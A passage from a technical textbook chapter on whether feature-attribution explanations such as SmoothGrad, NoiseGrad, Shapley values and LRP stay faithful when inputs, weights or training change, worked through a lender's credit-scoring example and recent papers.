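For images, a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values produces sharper maps, according to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021).

The textbook calls the result slightly less precise locally but much clearer, because the noise in the gradients cancels out and the main signal remains. This assumes that only noise cancels out, which was not true for the lender's two applicants, since $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ were both correct.

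### The model that SmoothGrad describes

With enough copies, SmoothGrad approaches the expected gradient under the noise. A gradient comes from differences between the model's outputs at neighbouring points, and the average of many differences equals the difference between the averages. So for a continuous model, such as a ReLU network,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)] = \nabla f_\sigma(x), \qquad f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)]$$

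Here $f_\sigma$ is a second, smoothed model. Its score for an applicant is the average of the scores the original model $f$ gives to noisy copies of the application. SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of $f_\sigma$, whether or not that gradient is faithful to $f$.

Averaging the gradients at perturbed inputs gives the gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$ only if the original model is continuous. If a lender's model has an income cut-off at 30,000, its gradient for income is zero on both sides of the cut-off. The average is therefore also zero, even though $f_\sigma$ slopes steeply near the cut-off.

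Noise can also create impossible inputs, such as pixels darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining graininess in SmoothGrad maps to these inputs and puts their share as high as 12.6 per cent. The textbook's version keeps every copy within the valid range, but then the equation above holds only approximately for pixels near the limits.

### Smoothing the lender's model

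Take $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ again, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both warning scores. The first applicant, at $(1.01, 1.00)$, has the higher score for debts. In a noisy copy, debts are still higher with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.01}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.53$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The smoothed attribution is therefore about $(0.53, 0.47)$. For the second applicant, at $(1.00, 1.01)$, it is $(0.47, 0.53)$. The distance between the two attributions falls from 1.41 to 0.08.

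Like the steady explanation $(0.5, 0.5)$, the smoothed attribution misstates the effect of a very small change, but it does better on larger changes. The table gives the infidelity of both attributions for the first applicant under Gaussian changes. Each figure is divided by the variance of the changes to make the rows comparable.

| Standard deviation of the changes | Gradient (1, 0) | SmoothGrad (0.53, 0.47) |
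|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

When the changes are as large as the noise, SmoothGrad has half the gradient's infidelity. No other attribution could do better there. Combining the formula that Yeh and colleagues give for the best explanation with a standard identity for Gaussian noise, Stein's lemma, gives

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \text{INFD}(\nabla f_\sigma) + \sigma^2\,\|\phi - \nabla f_\sigma(x)\|^2$$

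for any attribution $\phi$ and any continuous model, as long as the changes follow the same distribution as the noise.

### Two theorems in favour of smoothing

Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about smoothing any explanation, not only the gradient. Let $k(x, z)$ be the weight that the average at $x$ gives to a neighbour $z$, with weights that add up to 1 and depend only on where $z$ lies relative to $x$. For the smoothed explanation $\phi_k$,

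$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(\phi_k, f, x, r) \le \int \text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(\phi, f, z, r)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

The right-hand side is the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation around $x$, not its value at $x$, so smoothing can make an explanation less stable at a particular input. For example, an applicant at $(1.10, 1.00)$ is about 0.07 from the kink. The gradient is constant within 0.05 of this applicant, so its max-sensitivity at that radius is 0. SmoothGrad's is 0.25, because its noisy samples fall on both sides of the kink.

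Their other theorem concerns infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\phi, f, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

$C_1$ is the largest value, over all inputs $x$, of a ratio of two mean squares. The numerator measures how far the model's responses to a perturbation at the neighbours of $x$ are from its response at $x$. The denominator measures how far the neighbours' explanations are from predicting the response at $x$. $C_1$ is small when the explanation fluctuates much more than the model does. $C_2$ is never more than 1, and it is small when the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel. If the fraction in front of the integral is at most 1, the smoothed explanation is at least as faithful as the original explanations around $x$ are on average. Yeh and colleagues say that the average infidelity around $x$ is usually very close to the infidelity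 at $x$ itself.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The published version requires $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below $1/4$. When the perturbations are vanishingly small, every neighbour's gradient predicts that neighbour's response perfectly. The two quantities in $C_1$ are then equal, so $C_1 = 1$ for any model that isn't linear, and the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to the lender's model with perturbations as large as the noise, where $C_1$ is at least 0.36, even though smoothing clearly helps there. The theorem therefore shows that smoothing need not reduce faithfulness, but gives little help in predicting when it will.

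The experiments are more useful. Yeh and colleagues averaged each explanation over 200 noisy copies, using uniform noise, and reported results for 50 images.

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity before and after | Infidelity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| Gradient times input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| Gradient times input, ImageNet | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
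| Guided backpropagation times input, ImageNet | 1.09, 0.41 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Infidelity didn't rise in any of these cases, so smoothing doesn't always make an explanation less faithful. But the gain in stability doesn't reliably predict the gain in faithfulness. Smoothing made guided backpropagation far more stable on ImageNet but didn't improve its faithfulness, and it made the gradient more faithful on CIFAR-10 with no gain in stability.

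Yeh and colleagues also varied the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. Max-sensitivity fell as the radius grew, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Someone choosing the radius by stability alone would pick the largest one available, well past the radius where infidelity was lowest.

In another experiment, one network learned to recognise a bird or a frog from a photograph, and another learned to recognise it from a caption beside the photograph. Sixteen people saw explanations of both networks and judged whether each relied on the photograph or the caption. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy only rose from 47 to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

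### The case against smoothing

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They prove that composing a model with a kernel, as SmoothGrad in effect does, gives strictly more robust explanations. But they also prove that with SmoothGrad, an explanation can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They support this with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

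Much depends on how they measure faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, note that Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the measure of similarity is Euclidean distance. Gradient matching penalises an attribution by

$$\|\phi(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2$$

The plain gradient has a penalty of zero, so smoothing can only raise the penalty or leave it unchanged. For the lender's first applicant, SmoothGrad's penalty is 0.45. This matches the top row of the earlier table because infidelity divided by the variance becomes gradient matching as the changes shrink towards zero. Tan and Tian say their argument holds for any model, but smoothing adds no penalty if the model is linear, since its gradient is the same everywhere.

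A better reason for caution is that the speckle in a gradient map may reflect how the network works. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. If a network does that, a speckled map describes it accurately, while a smooth map describes a surrogate model. They call the difference between the two maps the "explanation gap".

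The gap is the difference in how much fine detail the two explanation maps contain, measured by an average called the expected frequency. A large gap means that smoothing has removed detail, but two maps with a small gap can still highlight different pixels. For example, turning a map upside down would move every highlighted pixel without changing the amount of detail.

### Whether the two sides disagree

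Tan and Tian's measure concerns faithfulness at a point, while Yeh and colleagues' experiments concern larger changes around it. The conflict would disappear if smoothing changed what the attribution measures, from the effect of a tiny change to the average effect of larger ones. The lender's table supports this, because the ranking of the same two attributions reverses as the changes grow.

Yeh and colleagues give a clearer example, a model with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient switches between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each time the gap between $a$ and $b$ grows by 1. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that $b$ doesn't matter. But raising $b$ by 4 raises the output to 18. SmoothGrad with a very wide average gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts the rise of 2. Yeh and colleagues therefore call the gradient unfaithful. But if $b$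 rises by only 0.05, the output stays at 16, as the gradient predicts and SmoothGrad does not.

This resolution works only if the user states the neighbourhood, which is one of the choices that Sarpong and Commey list. "Average effect under noise of 0.1" is a clear claim that could be true or false. SmoothGrad maps usually come with a label closer to "the reason for this applicant's score", which isn't clear enough to be true or false.

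The neighbourhood has to be the right kind as well as the right size. In the test by Kiourti and colleagues where SmoothGrad came last, pixels were set to black. This moves them all in one direction, so an average over small random changes in every direction may not predict the effect.

Changing the question also does not correct an explanation that was wrong to begin with. Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. For example, swapping the Shapley values of $3x_1 - 2x_2$ gives the wrong explanation $(-2x_2, 3x_1)$. Averaging over zero-mean noise leaves both scores unchanged, so the smoothed explanation is exactly as wrong as the original.

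People may reasonably want different neighbourhoods for different tasks. Tadesse and colleagues cite evidence that people do better with faithful explanations when they audit a model and with robust ones when they reason about what it would do in other cases. They propose choosing the balance openly, by minimising a weighted sum of the distance from the gradient and the differences between explanations of similar inputs. For just the lender's two applicants, this means choosing $E_1$ and $E_2$ to minimise

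$$\|E_1 - (1, 0)\|^2 + \|E_2 - (0, 1)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|E_1 - E_2\|^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the answers are the two gradients. With $\lambda = 1$ they are $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$, and as $\lambda$ grows they both approach $(0.5, 0.5)$. The user can at least see how much local accuracy they lose with each increase in stability.

### Using the median instead

An average is sensitive to extreme values, so *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposed MeTFA, a median-based method that works with any attribution method. It explains many noisy copies of the input and counts how many of each feature's scores exceed a threshold. If the true median were at or below the threshold, each score would have at most an even chance of exceeding it, and ten scores out of ten would do so less than once in a thousand tries. If all ten do exceed it, the user can conclude that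 the feature matters.

The same reasoning gives a confidence interval for the median. With ten scores, the range from the second lowest to the second highest contains the median about 98 per cent of the time. MeTFA makes its smoothed map by averaging only the scores inside such an interval.

Gan, Ji and colleagues tested how smoothing with MeTFA affects the faithfulness of five explanation methods for images, including the gradient and LIME. Standard tests of faithfulness add or delete pixels in order of their scores and track the model's output. The smoothed maps did slightly worse on some of these tests and clearly better on versions that used noisy images. This fits the idea that a smoothed map explains the model's output on noisy copies of an image rather than on the image itself. For a method that explains language models, however, MeTFA improved the standard scores too.

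The median can give very different scores from the average. About 53 per cent of the noisy copies of the first application have the gradient $(1, 0)$, so the median score is 1 for debts and 0 for missed payments. For the second application the medians are reversed. With enough copies, MeTFA would return the two original gradients, which are true at each point and no more stable than before. With only a few dozen copies, the confidence interval would include both zeros and ones, and the smoothed scores would fall in between.

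### Proofs of stability

A measurement of stability covers only the perturbations that someone tried. A certificate is a proof that covers all of them up to some limit. SmoothGrad comes with a simple one. If the model's gradient is never longer than $M$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{M}{\sigma}\,\|x - y\|$$

The limit for the lender's two applicants is 0.11, and the actual difference is 0.08. Doubling the noise halves the limit. The proof uses nothing about the gradient except its length, so the same certificate would apply to any smoothed attribution whose scores were no larger, however false it was.

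Another kind of certificate applies to explanations that mark each feature as important or unimportant. It guarantees something different from the stability discussed so far. If the user gives the model only the features marked important, revealing up to $r$ more will not change the predicted class.

Smoothing makes it possible to prove that revealing more features won't change a prediction. Suppose each class score is between 0 and 1, and the smoothed classifier averages the model's scores over many copies of the input, each of which keeps every visible feature with probability $\lambda$. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, so it changes each class score by at most $\lambda$. Revealing $r$ more features therefore can't change the predicted class if its lead over every other class is greater than $2\lambda r$. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and a lead of 0.8, the prediction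 is guaranteed to stay the same when any three features are added. A smaller $\lambda$ would extend the guarantee to more features, but each copy would contain very little of the input.

The guarantee can also be statistical. An evaluator picks random sets of up to $r$ extra features and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. By a standard inequality, 150 draws are enough to estimate that proportion to within 10 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence. This works on the original model without smoothing, but the sets that change the prediction might contain the features that matter most.

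Unlike the certificate for SmoothGrad, these certificates do test the model. If the marked features alone produce the class "cat" and no small addition overturns it, they are enough for that answer in a fairly strong sense. But they needn't be the features the model relied on when it saw the whole image. Marking every feature earns a perfect certificate, because there is nothing left to reveal. If the model happens to answer "cat" for a blank image, and goes on doing so when a few features appear, then marking nothing earns one too. And a proof that relies on smoothing is a proof about the smoothed classifier. (Similar certificates exist for circuits.)

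### Training the model to be easier to explain

A developer can train a model with less curvature instead of smoothing the explanation. Yeh and colleagues show that if $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature around $x$, the gradient's max-sensitivity is at most $Lr$ and its infidelity is at most $\frac{L^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|I\|^4$. Reducing the curvature therefore lowers both limits.

In an experiment on MNIST, an ordinary network was compared with one that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to cause mistakes. For the gradient multiplied by the input, max-sensitivity was 2.32 on the ordinary network and 0.21 on the adversarially trained one, and infidelity was 2.42 and 0.36 respectively. Some of the difference in infidelity may have nothing to do with better explanations, because if a network's output changes less when its input changes, the errors in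 predicting those changes will tend to be smaller.

Mehrpanah and colleagues instead replaced each ReLU in the network with a rounded version before training. Rounder units produced gradient maps with less fine detail, on average, across ten training runs for each dataset. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) likewise finds that smoother models have more robust explanations, and illustrates this with SHAP.

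Tan and Tian conclude that a robust model automatically provides robust explanations. As the lender's model shows, that can't be true if "robust" means only that the output changes slowly. Tiejin Chen and co-authors trained many models with different levels of resistance to attacks and found that the flatness that made predictions robust was the wrong property to target for explanations.

Training can also make one explanation method more stable and another less stable. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) attacked explanations of models trained on census data about people's incomes and measured what share of the top eight features remained in the top eight. With one version of its training method, the share rose from 87.6 to 97.5 per cent for the gradient but fell from 71.8 to 57.3 per cent for integrated gradients.

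Developers sometimes train models so that their explanations highlight what people consider the right evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that this training improved the plausibility of gradient-based explanations more consistently than their fidelity. One training objective made models more robust to changes in a misleading shortcut in the data, but made their explanations less faithful. The paper concludes that fidelity can't be inferred from robustness.

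All of these methods produce a new model, and the steadier explanations are of that model. Suppose the lender starts using $f_\sigma$ in place of $f$. The attribution $(0.53, 0.47)$, which was wrong about how the old model responds to small input changes, is the exact gradient of the new one. But the switch also raises the first applicant's risk score from 1.01 to about 1.06, so a lender that refuses anyone above 1.05 would have accepted this applicant before the switch and will refuse them after it. The new model may well be better to use, but anyone who wants to know why the lender refused an application last year still needs an explanation of the old one.

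## Perturbing the weights and retraining the model

When a lender changes its model, the kind of change partly determines whether the old explanations should still hold. Rounding the weights to save memory barely changes the scores, and some rearrangements of the weights don't change them at all. Retraining can produce a model that is as accurate as the old one but scores some applicants differently.

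Whether an explanation should survive changes to the weights or retraining depends on what it describes. If it describes the world, such as why borrowers default, it should survive any such change, because borrowers don't change when a lender edits its software. If it describes the network's internal mechanism, it should change whenever the network's parts change roles, even if every output stays the same. Most attributions describe the input–output function, meaning the scores the model gives to various inputs. They should stay the same if the function does, and they may change if retraining changes it. It is harder to say how much they should change when the function changes very slightly.

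### Noise that barely changes the outputs

Add a tiny ripple to the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$:

$$g(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.001\sin(1000x_1)$$

The two models' scores never differ by more than 0.001, but at the origin the gradient of $f$ is $(3, -2)$ and the gradient of $g$ is $(4, -2)$. Both gradients are correct, so a faithful gradient can change a lot when the outputs hardly change.

Shapley values can't do this. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied methods that take features away and record what happens to the score. These include Shapley values, LIME and leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time. Suppose the outputs of $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Then for Shapley values and leave-one-out,

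$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(g, x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Each feature's score is an average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without it. Replacing $f$ with $g$ moves each output by at most $\varepsilon$, so it moves each feature's score by at most $2\varepsilon$. Combining $d$ such changes into one distance gives the factor $\sqrt{d}$. The ripple can therefore move the Shapley values by about 0.003 at most, while it moves the gradient by 1.

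Stability tests on inputs had no such limit, because nobody knew how far the true explanation should move. Suppose the lender rounds its weights and knows that no output changed by more than 0.001. With four features, the true Shapley values can move by at most 0.004. If the lender's estimates move by 0.1, then either the estimates from before rounding or those from after must be wrong by at least 0.048. Passing the test still proves little, since Shapley values with two features' scores swapped would stay within the same limit.

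The limit is also loose. For an image of 784 pixels and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, it allows the attribution to move by 0.56, which could be more than the size of the attribution itself. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. Removing features can create applicants who could not exist, and $\varepsilon$ may have to cover those inputs too.

### Averaging over noisy weights

SmoothGrad averages explanations over noisy inputs. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, proposed averaging over noisy weights instead. Their method multiplies each weight by a random number close to 1, explains the same input with each noisy copy of the model, and averages the results:

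$$E_{\text{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} E\big(x, f(\cdot, W_i)\big), \qquad W_i = \hat{W} \cdot \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the trained weights, $M$ is the number of copies and $E$ is any explanation method.

Bykov and colleagues recommend enough noise to remove about 5 per cent of the model's accuracy above chance. A ten-class classifier that is right 86 per cent of the time would then be right about 82 per cent of the time. They want the noise to bring some of the copies close to changing their answer, which they expect to strengthen the signal in the explanation.

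They tested the method on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, using the gradient as the underlying explanation. The table gives averages over 256 images. Faithfulness is the correlation between the total attribution of 32 random pixels and the drop in the model's score when those pixels are turned black. The last column gives the share of the pixels with the highest attribution that lie inside a box around the digit.

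| Method | Max-sensitivity (low is good) | Faithfulness (high is good) | Pixels near the digit (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.341 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.059 | 0.347 | 0.83 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.022 | 0.364 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad together | 0.015 | 0.370 | 0.84 |

NoiseGrad cut max-sensitivity by 71 per cent, but the faithfulness correlation rose by only 0.02, and it varied between images with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Faithfulness didn't fall as stability improved, but judging the improvement by stability alone would greatly overestimate it.

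Like SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad explains a different model from the original, in this case an ensemble of slightly worse models. This is because the average of the noisy models' gradients is the gradient of their average output. How well the explanation describes the original model depends on how closely the ensemble resembles it.

### Different networks, same function

The lender's model $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the warning score for debts and $x_2$ the one for missed payments, can run on either of these networks:

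$$A(x) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad B(x) = x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Networks A and B give every applicant the same score. For the applicant at $(1.01, 1.00)$, the ReLU in A is on, and ablating it lowers the score from 1.01 to 1.00. The ReLU in B is off, so ablating it doesn't change the score. "The ReLU raises this applicant's score" is therefore true of A and false of B. But both networks have the same gradient for this applicant, $(1, 0)$, and the same Shapley values.

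*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) made this a requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks that give identical outputs on all inputs should also get identical attributions. Gradients meet this requirement, and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ in the bound shows that removal-based methods do too. LRP doesn't, because it passes scores back through the particular operations a network performs.

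*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives an example. Suppose $x_1x_2x_3 = 24$, and an LRP rule splits the credit for each multiplication equally. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, then $x_3$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets the 12. The leave-one-out scores are the same either way.

A user who sees an LRP score of 12 for $x_3$ will probably think that $x_3$ mattered more, not that it entered the calculation later. The score can therefore mislead even if it describes the mechanism, in which the network multiplied two of the numbers first. LRP can also misdescribe the mechanism, as it does for a rewrite in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). The rewrite starts from a network whose output doesn't depend on certain regions of an image. It adds two neurons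 that collect signals from those regions and cancel each other exactly, so the output still doesn't depend on them. One LRP rule moves nearly all the attribution to those regions because it counts only positive contributions and omits the negative ones that cancel them.

Rewrites like these are easy to make. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and no ReLUs. Any invertible matrix $Q$ gives a new network with the same outputs:

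$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1$$

Some changes to a ReLU network's weights don't affect its output. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that its internal activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. An explanation of a network's internal parts can therefore become false without the network's answers changing.

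Adding noise to the weights can distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms. Adding noise to the inputs can't, because both networks respond identically to every input. Braun and colleagues proved that, in their linear networks, the expected error under input noise depends only on the function, while the expected error under weight noise also depends on how the computation is divided among the layers. Stability under weight noise therefore depends partly on the mechanism.

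That is awkward for NoiseGrad if the aim is to explain the function. Suppose a third network carries $x_1$ in two separate neurons and computes

$$C(x) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(10x_1 - 9x_1 - x_2)$$

Network C computes the same function as network A, so it gives every applicant the same risk score. But if we multiply each weight entering the ReLU by separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and average the gradients, the result for the applicant at $(1.01, 1.00)$ is about $(0.56, 0.50)$ for network A and $(1.04, 0.50)$ for network C. The score for debts is nearly twice as large for network C.

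### Many equally good models

Retraining a model usually changes the function it computes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently on data from other sources. Even models that differ only in their random seed can rely on different shortcuts.

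The set of equally good models is also known as the Rashomon set. If $L(f)$ is a model's error and $L^*$ is the lowest error available, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$.

Suppose that the two warning scores were equal for every past borrower. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ then fit the lender's records equally well. If both scores average zero, the interventional Shapley values for an applicant with scores of $(1, 1)$ are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, respectively. Each explanation is correct for its own model. The difference matters for an applicant with heavy debts and no missed payments, because the three models make different predictions for that person.

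The observational method, which fills in absent features with likely values, returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ for all three models. It is stable under retraining because it uses only realistic inputs, on which the models never differ. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable for models that agree on all realistic inputs to get equal attributions. Equal attributions may suit someone studying borrowers, but they would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the first model uses missed payments.

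Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, examined where such differences come from. They trained networks in pools of 100, varying the initial weights, the order of the data, the random dropout of neurons, or all three. They then compared the top-scoring features between pairs of networks in the Rashomon set that predicted the same class for the same input. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap in these features, but on two image datasets the source of randomness mattered less.

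Changing the initial weights often produced the smallest Rashomon sets too, so having fewer good models didn't make their explanations more alike. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap isn't conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. The explanation method may also add noise. Sampling-based versions of SHAP, for example, can give different explanations for the same model and input. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this noise from differences between retrained models.

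### Does the type of model decide the explanation?

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared five types of model on 24 datasets. Four combined many decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. Training each type on every dataset with three random seeds produced 360 models. The study used rank correlation to measure how similarly each pair of models ordered the features by their SHAP values, using only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label, about 68 per cent of the total.

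Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 per cent had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear one. In data about criminal defendants, the main reason for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions under XGBoost and age under logistic regression. Among 200 people in a census dataset whose incomes the two models classified identically, the top three features differed for 99.5 per cent. Sex was consistently among the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach a different conclusion depending on the model.

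This doesn't mean that identical models got different explanations. The models gave the same label, but one might put the probability of high risk at 51 per cent and another at 99 per cent. For exact Shapley values that fill in absent features in the same way, the bound from Lin and colleagues also works in reverse:

$$\|f - g\|_\infty \ge \frac{\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(g, x)\|}{2\sqrt{d}}$$

The left-hand side is the largest gap between the two models' outputs over all inputs. If their Shapley values differ, their outputs must differ on some input, so the disagreement between Shapley values can be an accurate sign that the models are different.

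However, some of the disagreement may come from the explanation method. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the linear model, and the two algorithms can treat absent features differently. A smaller test used the same LIME procedure for every model, and the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which is also possible.

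To isolate the effect of model type, Thackshanaramana also trained models on identical data. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. This comparison, which the paper treats as its central result, is weaker than it looks because XGBoost with default settings makes no random choices for a seed to change, so the two runs probably produced the same model. Neural networks are a better test, and 34.4 per cent of pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially, compared with 40 to 49 per cent of pairs of different types. The type of model probably matters, but it doesn't determine the explanation alone, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the neural networks complicate the account.

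The paper also proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average correlation between the explanations from all pairs of models:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \rho\big(\phi_i(x), \phi_j(x)\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Thackshanaramana calculated the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. It did so in 89.2 per cent of cases with a score above 0.7 and 34.1 per cent of cases with a score below 0.5. These figures come from the same datasets that set the two thresholds, so the score may do worse on new data.

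Even if $R(x)$ does as well on new data, it predicts whether another model's explanation would be similar, not whether any explanation is true. The three models that fit the lender's records equally well have different interventional Shapley values, all of which are correct. Five explanations that share a bad baseline could also be similar to one another and all be misleading.

### When disagreement is a defect

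Disagreement between equally good models is a problem if the aim is to learn about the world. Someone who wants to know whether debts or missed payments cause default can't accept opposite answers from two models. Hancox-Li's case for robustness concerned this kind of claim, about real patterns in the world.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, illustrates the problem with 10,000 simulated credit scores from a known linear formula. Each score starts at 850 and gains 2.5 points for each unit of credit history. It loses 15 points for each credit inquiry, 4 for each delinquency and up to 100 in proportion to utilization, the share of available credit in use.

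Li trained five types of model, all with low error, and explained them with SHAP. Each feature's true importance is the size of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean.

| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
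| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

The disagreement is modest. Every model puts inquiries first and history second, and two reverse the bottom two features, which are nearly tied in the formula. Very small differences between models could produce this disagreement. The recurrent network's column is about 4.9 away from the true one, so the reversed bound requires a gap of only 1.2 points for some applicant, on a scale from about 500 to 975.

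Li uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data, not to the model. By this definition, the recurrent network's figures are slightly unfaithful even if they describe the network perfectly. Li also proves that if a simplified explanation is wrong in some region of the data, a shift towards that region will expose the error. Li therefore recommends building a set of explanations that are close to the truth and help a model predict well, and combining them. When GPT-4o predicted the simulated scores without an explanation, its typical error was 5.97 points. An explanation with 10 per cent noise reduced the error to 3.36, and the true one reduced it to 0.81.

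Useful predictions are some evidence that an explanation is true of the data. But Li's proof that such a set exists assumes that a badly wrong explanation can't give near-optimal predictions. The lender's records violate that assumption. If debts and missed payments always matched in the past, the explanation "only missed payments matter" would give perfect predictions even if debts were the real cause.

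Combining explanations also can't remove an error that all the good models share. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous. Since the ink reflected the doctors' judgment, any model trained to be as accurate as possible on those images would need to use it. Explanations of a hundred such models could all highlight the ink and describe the models accurately, even though ink doesn't cause cancer. Li separates claims about a model, a sample, a population and a causal mechanism, and doesn't claim that the set of good models reveals causes.

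If an explanation is meant to explain one model, it doesn't have to agree with explanations of other models. DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes comparison across models in its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, but says it is unclear whether the explanations should agree, since different models may learn different but valid rationales. Thackshanaramana considers a similar defence and rejects it because the disagreement is concentrated in particular cases. But if models differ mainly in how they treat certain applicants, their explanations should also differ mainly for those applicants.

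Averaging several models' Shapley values doesn't help here either, because the average is the exact explanation of a model that averages their scores, and the lender may never have used that model.

Thackshanaramana recommends that when $R(x)$ is below 0.5, nobody should present a single model's explanation as the official reason, and a person should review the case. Human review may well be a good idea when the reason would have been different under an equally accurate model. But if the lender used the model $x_1$ to refuse someone, that person's debts were the reason, even if missed payments would have been the reason under another model. The lender can say so truthfully, and can add that its choice of model was partly arbitrary.

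## When different methods agree

To tell the applicant truthfully that debts were the reason, the lender needs a correct explanation of its model. So far it has used one explanation method and changed the input, the weights or the training. It can also keep all of those fixed and apply a second method. If LIME and integrated gradients both name debts, the two explanations agree. This agreement is different from stability, which concerns a single method. LIME is stable if it keeps naming debts when the application changes slightly.

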